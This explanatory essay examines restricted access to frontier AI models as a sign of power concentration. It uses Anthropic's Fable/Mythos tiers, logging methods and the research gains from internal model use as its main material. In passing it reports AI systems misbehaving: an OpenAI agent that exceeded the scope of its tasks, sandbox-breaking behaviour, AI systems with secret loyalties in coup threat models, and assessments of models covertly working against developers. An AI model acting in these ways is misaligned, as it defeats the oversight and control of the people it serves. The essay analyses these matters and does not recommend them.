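# Narrowing access to frontier AI models as an indicator of control

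## What access to a frontier model is, and why restricting it can shift power

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. The few companies that build such models choose who may use them, sometimes under orders from a government. They sell many models to any customer who accepts the standard terms, which is called general availability. They keep others for internal use, or offer them only to organisations that the company or a government has individually approved. A provider can later cut off a customer, and a government can order it to cut off a whole country.

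Anyone judging such a restriction has to ask who can now do something that others cannot, and who decided that. The answers do not depend on the reason for the restriction, which may well be a sincere concern for safety.

### What a user actually gets

A model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that runs them. Anyone with the file and enough specialised chips can run the model, study its inner workings and change it by further training. Almost all customers of the leading companies lack the file and use a hosted service instead. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through a programming interface (an API). The developer's or a cloud company's computers then run the model and send back the answer.

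Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's machines, where the developer can enforce rules of use, watch for misuse and withdraw access. The researcher Toby Shevlane introduced the term "structured access" for this, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The developer enforces these rules through safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse certain requests or pass them to a weaker model. Users cannot switch these off on a hosted service, but they can on an open-weight model, which people can download and run without the developer's further consent. The computer scientists Parth Asawa and Joseph Gonzalez note in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026) that nobody currently has a way to enforce safeguards on an open-weight model after a broad release.

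### From the developer's own staff to everybody

Access to an AI model can be fully open, fully closed, or somewhere in between. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud or API, downloadable, and fully open. Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, call the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy because intermediate options exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places Google's Flamingo at the closed end and lists Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as open-weight models. Llama 4 and R1 are not fully open because a fully open release also includes the training data and code.

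These scales rank access by the parts of a model that a user can work with. Permission matters more for a question about control, because two customers may use the same API even if only one of them needed approval. It therefore helps to order the levels by who may use the model and who can refuse access.

| Level | Who can use the model | Who can refuse or withdraw access |
|---|---|---|
| Developer only | The developer's staff and its own automated systems | The developer's leadership |
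| Government | Chosen agencies, besides the developer | The developer, the government, or both |
| Vetted access | Users whom a provider or government has approved individually | Whoever runs the approval process |
| General availability | Anyone who accepts the ordinary terms | The provider, or a government by order |
| Open weights | Anyone with a copy and enough chips | Nobody, for copies already downloaded |

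The top row describes a situation that reportedly already exists. HuffPost Greece, in *OpenAI και Anthropic*, relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are both developing unreleased models well above their public ones. Axios based its report on more than twenty people with knowledge of internal discussions. This evidence is second-hand and doesn't include a measurement of the gap, but it is roughly what one should expect at this level, because outsiders have no model to test.

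### One model in a public and a restricted version

A developer can offer two levels of access to the same model. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and described them as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

Fable and Mythos 5 differ in their safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check what users send to Fable, looking for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and for signs of distillation (training another model on Fable's outputs to copy its abilities). When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic lifts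 the cyber safeguards for approved cyber defenders using Mythos 5. For selected biologists, it planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. One set of weights yields at least three different products. Anthropic charged the same for Fable and Mythos, so which one a customer could use depended on permission rather than price.

By Anthropic's early count, more than 95% of sessions with Fable, the public version, involved no fallback, and in those Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos. But the restrictions affect users unevenly. An accountant loses nothing, while a virologist or a penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems to find their weaknesses) can't use Fable for the core of the job. When Anthropic ran offensive cyber tasks with the classifiers set to block outright, Fable made no progress. These are the company's own figures, and the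 cyber test included no attempts to get around the safeguards.

The split has lasted. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also share one model, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, though the classifiers still stop penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research tasks. Enterprise customers without approval fall between the public and restricted tiers. They can use Mythos 5.2 inside a product that scans code for vulnerabilities, but they cannot use the model freely. During training, Anthropic also limited certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving model architectures. Approval for Mythos does not lift this limit, because it is in the shared model.

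### Why a restriction might indicate control

The argument that restricted access is a sign of control runs as follows:

1. Capability confers power.
2. A capability that others lack confers power relative to them.
3. Outsiders can observe who has access more easily than they can observe what a gatekeeper intends (the gatekeeper being whoever's consent decides whether a user gets in).
4. So people who worry about concentrated power should watch access.

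*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, adapts a definition from the sociologist Max Weber, under which an actor has power if it can secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. A model that finds exploitable flaws in software helps an actor do this. A thief with such a model gains much more against a bank that lacks one, because a bank with the same model can look for the flaws too. This is why the argument that restricting access can shift power depends so much on exclusivity.

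*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) treats exclusive access to powerful capabilities as one of three risk factors for a seizure of power, alongside AI systems built to be loyal to particular leaders and systems with secret loyalties. Coups have needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials who can refuse. AI that does their work removes that need. If only a few executives or officials have AI that is very good at cyber offence, weapons design, strategy and persuasion, nobody else has comparable means of noticing or resisting a coup attempt. The argument explains how restricted access could shift power, but it concerns systems well beyond those of 2025 and does not show that any present restriction is dangerous.

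Stead and Hobbs call the general condition "asymmetric software access" and describe three speeds at which it could arise. A lab or country might build up a lead gradually. It might gain one rapidly because its AI improves itself. Or someone might suddenly take control of existing systems by hacking them or through policy, force or coercion. Howard (2023) noted in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that people with the full model, unlike users of a narrow service, can fine-tune it, study its weights and use it to build the next one. This was an early reason to expect a lead to grow. He was writing against proposals to license model development. He also stressed how easily people can copy or steal weights, which is a reason to doubt that exclusivity would last.

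The premise about observation is the weakest of the three, because the indicator works worst where access is narrowest. Terms of access are often public, and refused applicants know they were refused. But a model that never leaves the developer may have neither public terms nor refused applicants. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points to governments' lack of oversight of systems that companies use internally. Outside evaluators do not fully solve this because, as Asawa and Gonzalez observe, the labs still decide who gets to evaluate, what is in scope and how much becomes public.

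### A responsible developer would restrict too

Wide access also helps attackers. Anthropic argues that models of this class could give malicious actors help they could not get elsewhere, and that much advanced use is dual-use, meaning the same question is useful to a defender and to a criminal. If the request does not reveal the danger, a filter on requests has to block honest users along with dishonest ones. The obvious remedy is to check who is asking, so a developer can have reason to vet users even if it does not want control.

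Filters can also be bypassed. An external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards generally) in over 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short time, and Anthropic concedes that preventing them completely is probably impossible. A cautious developer that did not yet trust its filters would keep the model from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Companies are not alone in this view, since in 2023 Seger and colleagues recommended against unrestricted release of the most capable models and proposed staged and gated access instead.

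So both kinds of developer would do the same thing, and that limits what anyone can infer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer seeking control would restrict a given model nine times in ten, and one that cared only about safety eight times in ten. Seeing the restriction then multiplies the odds that control was the aim by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. That is almost no evidence. (The two aims can also sit in the same company. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware, for *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held", while pointing to the commercial pressure on the firms that hold them.)

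One objection to restricting access is that it weakens defenders. Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks told Help Net Security, for *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), that a capability held by 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry", whereas general release lets defenders work at attackers' speed. He offered no measurement, and 200 well-chosen organisations might maintain software that millions of others run. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that attackers keep near-frontier capability regardless, so a state cut off from the frontier can have to defend against strong attacks with weaker tools.

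Much of this disagreement is about how soon attackers could get an equivalent model elsewhere. If they could get one within weeks, restricting access would mostly hurt defenders who weren't approved, whereas a year's delay would give approved defenders that long to fix vulnerabilities. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate from September 2026 that open-weight models trailed the leading closed American models by just over four months overall. The lag in a specialised skill like exploit writing could be quite different.

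### Exclusive control, and why motive is a separate matter

An actor or small group has exclusive control over a capability when it can use the capability and deny it to others who have no adequate substitute.

The definition refers to a capability, such as finding flaws in industrial software, rather than a named model, because a company can have sole control of a product that nobody needs. "Can deny" includes an ability that nobody has used yet, so a hosted model on sale to everyone may already be under exclusive control if no rival comes close. This ability became visible in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to a US export-control directive. *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that access can be revoked, and that a government can restore it selectively to partners it trusts. An organisation approved for access has a privilege, but control stays with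 the gatekeeper unless the organisation can also keep others out.

A substitute is adequate only if the people denied access can use it for the task they need to do, and soon enough to matter. Freely downloadable weights are little help to someone without the chips to run them. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, so even when anyone can download a model, a few companies control most of the capacity to run it at scale.

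None of the conditions depends on the actor's motive. For example, an invented company, Halden, has a model that finds flaws in the control software of water plants. Because it sincerely fears sabotage, Halden gives the model only to twelve utilities it has vetted. A year later, those twelve have repaired their plants, insurers have started to require the same repairs of every utility, and the remaining utilities accept whatever terms Halden offers because no other tool finds the flaws. They would be in the same position if Halden's directors had planned this from the start. A rival could end Halden's hold over them by publishing the weights of a model that finds the same flaws, even if Halden's motive stayed the same.

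*AI Behind Closed Doors* describes the sincere case on a larger scale, in which governments come to depend on a company's AI for critical operations and the company gains political power without anyone having set out to seize it. Motive still helps predict whether access will widen again, because a gatekeeper that restricted it out of fear of misuse has a reason to widen it when the danger passes, unlike one that wanted the advantage.

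### What a restriction can and cannot prove

A well-documented restriction shows that someone controls access to a model and that some users are denied it. If a check also confirms that those users have no adequate substitute, the evidence shows exclusive control over that capability on that date. The main advantage of using access as an indicator is that neither conclusion requires judging anyone's intentions.

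Restricting access to a frontier model is evidence only about whether a group is acquiring power, and does not prove that anyone has abused that control or will. Stead and Hobbs reserve the term "extreme" power concentration for cases where AI lets a small group gain enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, in a way that becomes entrenched and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. To get there, the group must also use its power against the majority and make the result last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says that anyone who argues from concentration to catastrophe or permanent disempowerment must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Courts, competitors, legislators and a company's own staff can all still intervene.

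Power can also become concentrated when access is open. Stead and Hobbs describe one route in which a developer makes its AI widely available and refuses no one, but still captures almost all of the economic benefit because of how the market is structured.

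## Recording a restriction and measuring how narrow access has become

People who argue about a restriction often disagree about facts, such as which version of the model it covered or whether it has since ended. With a written log, they can settle these facts before they discuss motive. Each restriction needs its own entry. For example, if a company withholds a model and a government later orders the company to cut off foreign customers, the log needs two entries because the gatekeepers differ and the restrictions may end on different days.

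The table below shows a completed entry for Claude Mythos 5.2. Most of it comes from Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Help Net Security listed the blocked tasks and the outside testers.

| Field | Entry for Mythos 5.2 | Best source for this field |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 9 November 2026 | Launch post or legal order |
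| Model | Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2 | System card |
| Capability withheld | Penetration testing, exploit generation, most biology research tasks | System card, then tests of the public version |
| People excluded | Everyone outside two verification programmes, except for limited use by enterprise customers through a code-scanning product | Legal order or contract, then help page |
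| Gatekeeper | Anthropic | Legal order or contract |
| Stated reason | Possible misuse for cyberattacks or dangerous weapons | Launch post or text of the order |
| Evidence offered | System card; tests before release by the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR | System card, then the testers' own reports |
| Published criteria | Product page names the eligible professions but no standard for approval | Help page or application form |
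| Appeal route | None on the product page | Contract or help page |
| Expiry date | None on the product page | Legal order or contract |
| Later changes | Empty at launch | Dated copies of all the above |

The capability field should name tasks rather than a product. When a field is left blank, the log's author should record where they looked. If the product page mentions no appeal route, for example, a customer's contract might still contain one.

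### Which sources to trust

A legal order or contract is the best source on who is excluded, who decides and when the restriction ends, because it binds the parties, but contracts are rarely public. The next best sources are usually help pages and system cards (the reports developers publish about a model's tests and safeguards). Help pages are better for the current rules on who may apply, and system cards for what the model can do. Press reports citing named officials come next, and those citing unnamed sources come last.

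The stated reason is an exception to this order, because a launch post conclusively shows what reason the company gave, but not whether the company was sincere.

A system card is a developer's account of its own model. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and noted that it relied substantially on evidence outsiders could not see, including internal evaluations and a staff survey. METR later spent about 11 weeks with the company's internal data and concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated how much AI development inside the company was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The "evidence offered" field should therefore separate what outsiders can check from what the developer has only summarised.

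Unnamed sources are weak evidence about terms of access, but they may be the only evidence about a model that a developer keeps to itself. A careful researcher records how many people the outlet relied on, counts ten newspapers repeating one Axios story as one source, and marks the entry as provisional until a document confirms it.

### Keeping dated copies

Developers revise system cards after publishing them, sometimes within a day. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview on 7 April, and on 8 April it removed a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model. Two days after publishing the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also titled *System Card* (2026), Anthropic changed how one of Fable's safeguards worked and updated the description. In the same revision, it corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. Anyone who copied a score from those figures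 on 9 June could have credited the restricted model with the public model's result and misjudged the capability gap between the two.

Anthropic listed these edits in a changelog. Product and help pages often have no changelog, and a company may overwrite them when the next version arrives. Outsiders can keep their own record. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* archives the June card and notes that Anthropic added a suspension notice to its launch announcement after the US export-control directive of 12 June.

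Anyone recording a restriction should save the whole page that states it, with the address and time, and put a second copy in a public web archive so that others can check it. When the terms change, the recorder should add a new dated line to the log instead of editing the old one, so that readers can tell whether access has widened or narrowed.

### Four measures

- Capability gap = score of the best restricted model − score of the best generally available model, on the same test
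- Access delay = date of general availability − date of first restricted use
- Breadth = number of organisations admitted, and number of countries they are in
- Price ratio = price of the restricted model ÷ price of the best generally available model

The price ratio is the easiest to work out. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 have the same starting price, so the ratio is 1. When two models use very different amounts of text to do the same job, the cost of a completed task is a better comparison.

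The number of users with access needs to be counted separately for each version, because a new version can start with narrower access than the old one. Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing, its programme for vetted defenders, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, yet Mythos 5.1 was at first available only in the United States, according to the software company Vellum. Indirect users also need a separate count, because including every enterprise customer with the code-scanning product would make Mythos 5.2 look widely available. The share of applicants admitted would be more informative than either count, but calculating it requires the number of refusals, which is not on the product page.

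Access delay is measured for each capability, so one model can have several delays. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and released Fable 5 to the public 63 days later. Fable 5 scored 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, and Mythos Preview scored 77.8%, according to R&D World (2026). The public therefore had coding ability of that level after 63 days (slightly longer if the delay is counted from when Anthropic's own staff got access), but Fable still blocked exploit writing in November.

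A restriction that is still in place has no end date yet. If vetted users got a capability 200 days ago and the public still lacks it, the log should record the delay as "200 days or more".

Leaving out models that are still restricted makes access look faster than it is, because longer restrictions are more likely to be still in place. Suppose the public got three of five models after 30, 60 and 90 days, and the other two are still restricted after 200 and 300 days. The average for the three released models is 60 days. If both remaining restrictions ended today, the average for all five would be 136 days. Neither has ended, so the true average will be higher.

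The median (the middle value) works better in this example. It is 90 days, however long the last two models take to be released. But if a sixth model had been restricted only 20 days ago, the median would be uncertain, because that model's wait could end up on either side of the middle. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and they usually use the Kaplan–Meier estimator. Applied here, it estimates the chance of release at each waiting time from the models that had waited at least that long. The 20-day model counts for its first 20 days and then drops out of the calculation.

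### The gap between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Because these two versions share one set of weights, any real difference between their scores comes from the safeguards. Anthropic's product page gives these results for the tests on which Mythos 5.2 has its own score:

| Test | Mythos 5.2 | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 75.3% | 74.6% | 58.7% | 0.7 points |
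| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 76.3% | no score | 67.6%, without safeguards | unknown |
| CVE Rediscovery (cybersecurity) | 89.6% | no score | 81.3%, without safeguards | unknown |
| De novo binder design (proteins) | 85.1% | no score | 82.6%, without safeguards | unknown |

In Terminal-Bench-Science, a model plans a scientific investigation, runs it on a computer and checks its own work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best public model from another company in Anthropic's table, scored 68.1%, so Fable 5.2 is the right comparison. The gap between the restricted model and Fable 5.2 is 75.3 − 74.6 = 0.7 percentage points.

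That difference is probably too small to distinguish from chance. Vellum reports a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model for the same test in Anthropic's previous table. If the errors here are similar and the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, roughly 5 to 6 points. It may be smaller, because both versions presumably attempted the same tasks, but calculating it would require task-by-task results.

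A small average can also hide a large loss for a few users. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Fable 5 scored 84.3% in June and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, a gap of 3.7 points. R&D World reports that Fable's safeguards refused 20.9% of the trials. If the two versions performed identically on all the others, then

gap = share of trials refused × average loss on those trials

and the average loss on the refused trials was 3.7 ÷ 0.209, or about 18 points. Someone whose whole job triggers the safeguards should therefore expect a loss much nearer 18 points than 3.7. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that the next version, Fable 5.1, trailed its restricted twin by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench because cyber safeguards interrupted tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

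Scores from different test set-ups should never be used to calculate the gap between two models. Opus 4.8's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 74.6% to 82.7% when Anthropic changed the harness, the software through which the model operates the computer. That increase is more than twice the gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The gap cannot be computed for cybersecurity, the capability that matters most in this case. Substituting Opus 5.5 for Fable does not solve the problem, because Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 without its safeguards on CVE Rediscovery, in which models look for 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities. The resulting difference, 89.6 − 81.3 = 8.3 points, is between two restricted configurations.

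Fable's own score could be well below or well above that of Opus 5.5. The fallback to Opus 4.8 on flagged requests would lower its score. But Anthropic let the previous version, Fable 5.1, look for vulnerabilities in source code, and if Fable 5.2 is also allowed to, it might complete much of this test without the fallback. The published figures are consistent with any gap from almost nothing to 89.6 points.

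To close the question, someone would have to run Fable 5.2 on the same tasks as Mythos 5.2, with the same harness and the same effort setting. They would count the fallback model's answers as Fable's, because those are what a customer receives, and publish how often the safeguards intervened. They would also need scores on the same tasks for the best public models from other companies. (On CyScenarioBench each developer's score comes from different tasks, so the 61% for OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Cyber can't be compared with Anthropic's results.)

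The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, and the firm included those answers in the score, as *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes. Independent testers could not test Mythos 5, because Anthropic had not released it to the public. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access for outside evaluators, black-box, grey-box and white-box, each of which gives more information about the model than the one before. Black-box access, in which the tester only sends requests and reads the answers, should be enough to measure the gap between the public and restricted versions if it covers both.

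### What the record misses

A log can only include models that someone outside the developer has heard of. On 5 November 2026, METR disclosed three unreleased Anthropic models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, their training ended in July, August–September and September–October respectively. METR also listed an unreleased model from 2022. A log kept from public documents could not have included Model 2 until at least 97 days after its training ended.

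Leaving out the best restricted model can make the measured capability gap too small, but never too large. Missing models also change the measured pace of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up at Anthropic from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

METR had unusually deep access, but Anthropic redacted much of the report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders can't tell how much each one influenced the decision.

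Users sometimes reveal restricted access that the developer has not disclosed. On the day Anthropic launched the 5.2 models, a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a mathematical proof produced with a "non-public Anthropic model". Denar's *Anthropic шокираше* reports that Anthropic would neither confirm nor deny that this was Fable 5.2. Selected partners had been using Fable 5.2 for some time before the launch. Without knowing when they started, outsiders cannot calculate the access delay, even though the model is now on general sale.

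Breadth is also hard to judge when a developer reports only the number of partners. A figure such as "approximately 150 new organizations" does not show whether they are hospitals and water companies or the developer's own investors and largest customers. The developer may have a good reason to withhold the names, since a list of everyone with a powerful hacking tool would help thieves decide where to steal it. A breakdown by sector and country would reveal much less to thieves and still let readers answer most of the question about control.

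The last weakness is that the seller picks the tests. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) cites a footnote in which Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 is roughly on par with Opus 5.5 at finding vulnerabilities on its other evaluations. The 8.3-point lead on CVE Rediscovery is therefore the favorable result. Anthropic also expressed that lead as 10.2% more vulnerabilities found, which is correct as a ratio (89.6 ÷ 81.3) but sounds larger.

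A company that sells both versions benefits if the restricted one looks far ahead on specialised work and the public one looks nearly as capable on everything else. Anthropic's table gives that impression. It may also be accurate, but outsiders could check only by running their own tests. An observer can at least keep the developer from choosing which tests the log covers by fixing the set before a launch and recording "no score" for any test the developer leaves out.

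## Models withheld from the public but used by their developer

Whether the three unreleased models that METR disclosed gave Anthropic an advantage depends on what its staff did with them. A developer that decides against selling a model can leave it unused, let a small team test it for dangerous behaviour, or use it for its own research. Customers have no access in any of these cases, and a log that records only "withheld" does not distinguish them.

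### Why only internal use widens the lead

A model that nobody runs is a loss for its developer, which paid to train it and gets neither revenue nor help from it. The staff keep what they learned by training it, but they would have learned the same if the company had put the model on sale immediately.

Safety testing is harder to classify. Testers mostly learn about the model's faults, but a team that works out why an agent ignores its instructions also learns something about building a more reliable agent. This benefit is probably small compared with what a company gains when its researchers use the model every day.

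Internal use gives those researchers a tool that nobody else can buy. They don't even have to talk to the model. If they train its successor on data that the withheld model generated, they have used it. The gain can then build on itself:

1. The developer trains a model that is better than anything on sale.
2. Its researchers use the model to write code, run experiments and prepare training data.
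3. They finish the next model sooner than they would have with the best public one.
4. They switch to the next model, while everyone else still works with an older one.

A simple formula shows how much this is worth:

lead gained = (developer's research speed − rival's research speed) × time

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer does research 2.0 times as fast with its unreleased model as it would without any AI, and a rival works 1.6 times as fast with the best public model. After five months the developer has gained 0.4 × 5 = 2 months of unaided research on the rival. If the developer releases each model once it has a better one, the rival speeds up too, and the lead may grow by the same two months every five months. The lead compounds only if the difference in speed grows, for example because each new model helps more than the last or because the developer waits longer before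 each release.

A rival developer may also have an unreleased model, as Axios reported of both OpenAI and Anthropic. If the two models are equally good, neither company gains an advantage over the other, but both gain one over every firm, university and government agency that can use only the models on sale.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first. If those systems automate much of AI research, progress could speed up inside one company without outsiders noticing, and nothing would prompt governments to respond. The argument depends on research speeding up as a whole, which faster coding may not achieve if experiments still have to wait for chips.

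The best outside estimate so far comes from METR, which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches newsletter article that is highly critical of Anthropic, adds that the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times and that about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic's models would have improved at about 1.2 times the old rate without that help. But the estimate covers all of Anthropic's AI use, including models that any rival could buy, so the part due to withheld models must be smaller.

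### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, before it listed on the stock market. In an amended version, the company described the loop much as its critics do. Each version of Claude helps to build the next, it wrote, and the computing power it devotes to internal use keeps accelerating development, "further strengthening our leadership position". Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reproduces the passage and gives these figures from the same filing:

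- At the prices customers pay, the monthly value of internal Claude use first exceeded the company's personnel costs (excluding stock-based pay) in April 2026.
- That value rose more than 250-fold between January and September.
- Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September.
- Code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 average in the three months to the end of September.

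A company can face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence than a blog post would be that the company believes internal use helps it stay ahead. It is weaker evidence of how much internal use helps, because a prospectus is also meant to sell shares. Customer prices measure what the usage would have cost an outsider, but are a poor guide to what the work was worth. The amount of code is also a poor guide, because engineers contributed 45 times as much code while METR found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast.

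The figures also don't separate unreleased models from public ones. If most of the 250-fold rise came from public models, a rival with enough money could have bought the same help. An outsider would need usage broken down by model and date to know what Anthropic gained by withholding models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. In his summary, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Anthropic also warns in the filing that using AI to build later models could pose a considerable safety risk, but says it expects its safety work to keep that risk manageable. Anthropic has therefore told investors about a commercial reason to use its best models internally as early as it can, as well as a safety reason to wait.

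### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September 2026. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. ITPro, which also covered *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, said the reason was that an agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks.

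The reason for the halt applies inside OpenAI as well. A filter that blocks criminals' requests guards against misuse by customers, but an agent that exceeds its instructions is dangerous to whoever runs it, and OpenAI's researchers would be running it close to the company's own code and training systems. If they stopped using the agent for research, OpenAI lost a product and gained nothing in return. If they kept using it under closer monitoring, OpenAI may have kept the research benefit while its customers got nothing.

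KTVU does not report which of these happened. OpenAI said in November that it planned for outside assessors to examine safeguards for models "during training and internal use" and to get access to some unreleased models. This suggests that OpenAI uses at least some models before it releases them, but does not show that GPT-6.1 Astra is one of them. A fair log entry would be "withheld from customers from 28 September, internal use unknown".

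### Anthropic's commitments of 30 November

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave more detail about his company's own limits in an essay on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls them first steps towards a law he wants for all frontier developers. The table combines the accounts in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

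| Measure | Effect on customers | Effect on Anthropic's own research |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) of the next model moves from November to January | They get that model later | A delay of at least six weeks, though smaller-scale research continues |
| 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier | None directly | Nobody uses the new model to improve future models; safety and security work can start once the model is approved for internal use |
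| Later full internal deployment of one frontier model | None directly | Wider use by staff starts later |
| Pause in the general release of some new frontier models | No access until Anthropic improves its detection and prevention of misuse | None from this measure alone |

The delay to pre-training is the hardest of these to explain as a bid for control. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, the delay would give up half that lead. He says no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety progress by January is unsatisfactory. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees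 to safety projects.

The 14-day wait delays research much less, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. If they work at 1.8 times their unaided speed with the old model and 2.0 times with the new one (invented numbers again), they lose 14 × 0.2 = 2.8 days of unaided research per model. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days. On the same assumptions, researchers would then lose 12 to 18 days. He argues that even a short wait stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and says Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

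Together, the wait and the release pause allow the kind of internal use that widens a developer's lead. Anthropic's researchers may use a new model to build its successor from the fifteenth day, while customers wait until Anthropic thinks its misuse safeguards are adequate. The difference has a good safety reason, since a company can supervise its own staff much more closely than millions of strangers, but it would still give Anthropic a tool that others lack.

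Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check any of this. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day pre-training starts. Anthropic also draws the line between capability research and exempt safety work, and Amodei has named nobody to check the 14-day wait or publish a record of which jobs used the new model. The newsletter did find some evidence for the delay. The October prospectus already mentioned a decision to postpone pre-training "for more than a month", and because a false statement there would carry legal risk, the author concludes that something really was postponed. No such evidence exists yet for the 14-day wait.

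Anthropic can also reverse these measures. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents them as experiments, not permanent commitments. In February 2026 the company had dropped a promise to pause training when a model's abilities outran its safety controls, and Firstpost reports that it cited heightened competition and the lack of effective regulation. Both conditions persist. Amodei himself says that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

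### What embedded evaluators can see

Checking a claim about internal use requires someone inside the company who does not answer to it. In September, Amodei promised to give independent evaluators roughly the same access to Anthropic as an employee, including a desk, a badge, a company computer and direct access to staff, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). The evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this "employee-like access".

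On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length:

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on time and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on scope | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
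| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results about internal-only models |
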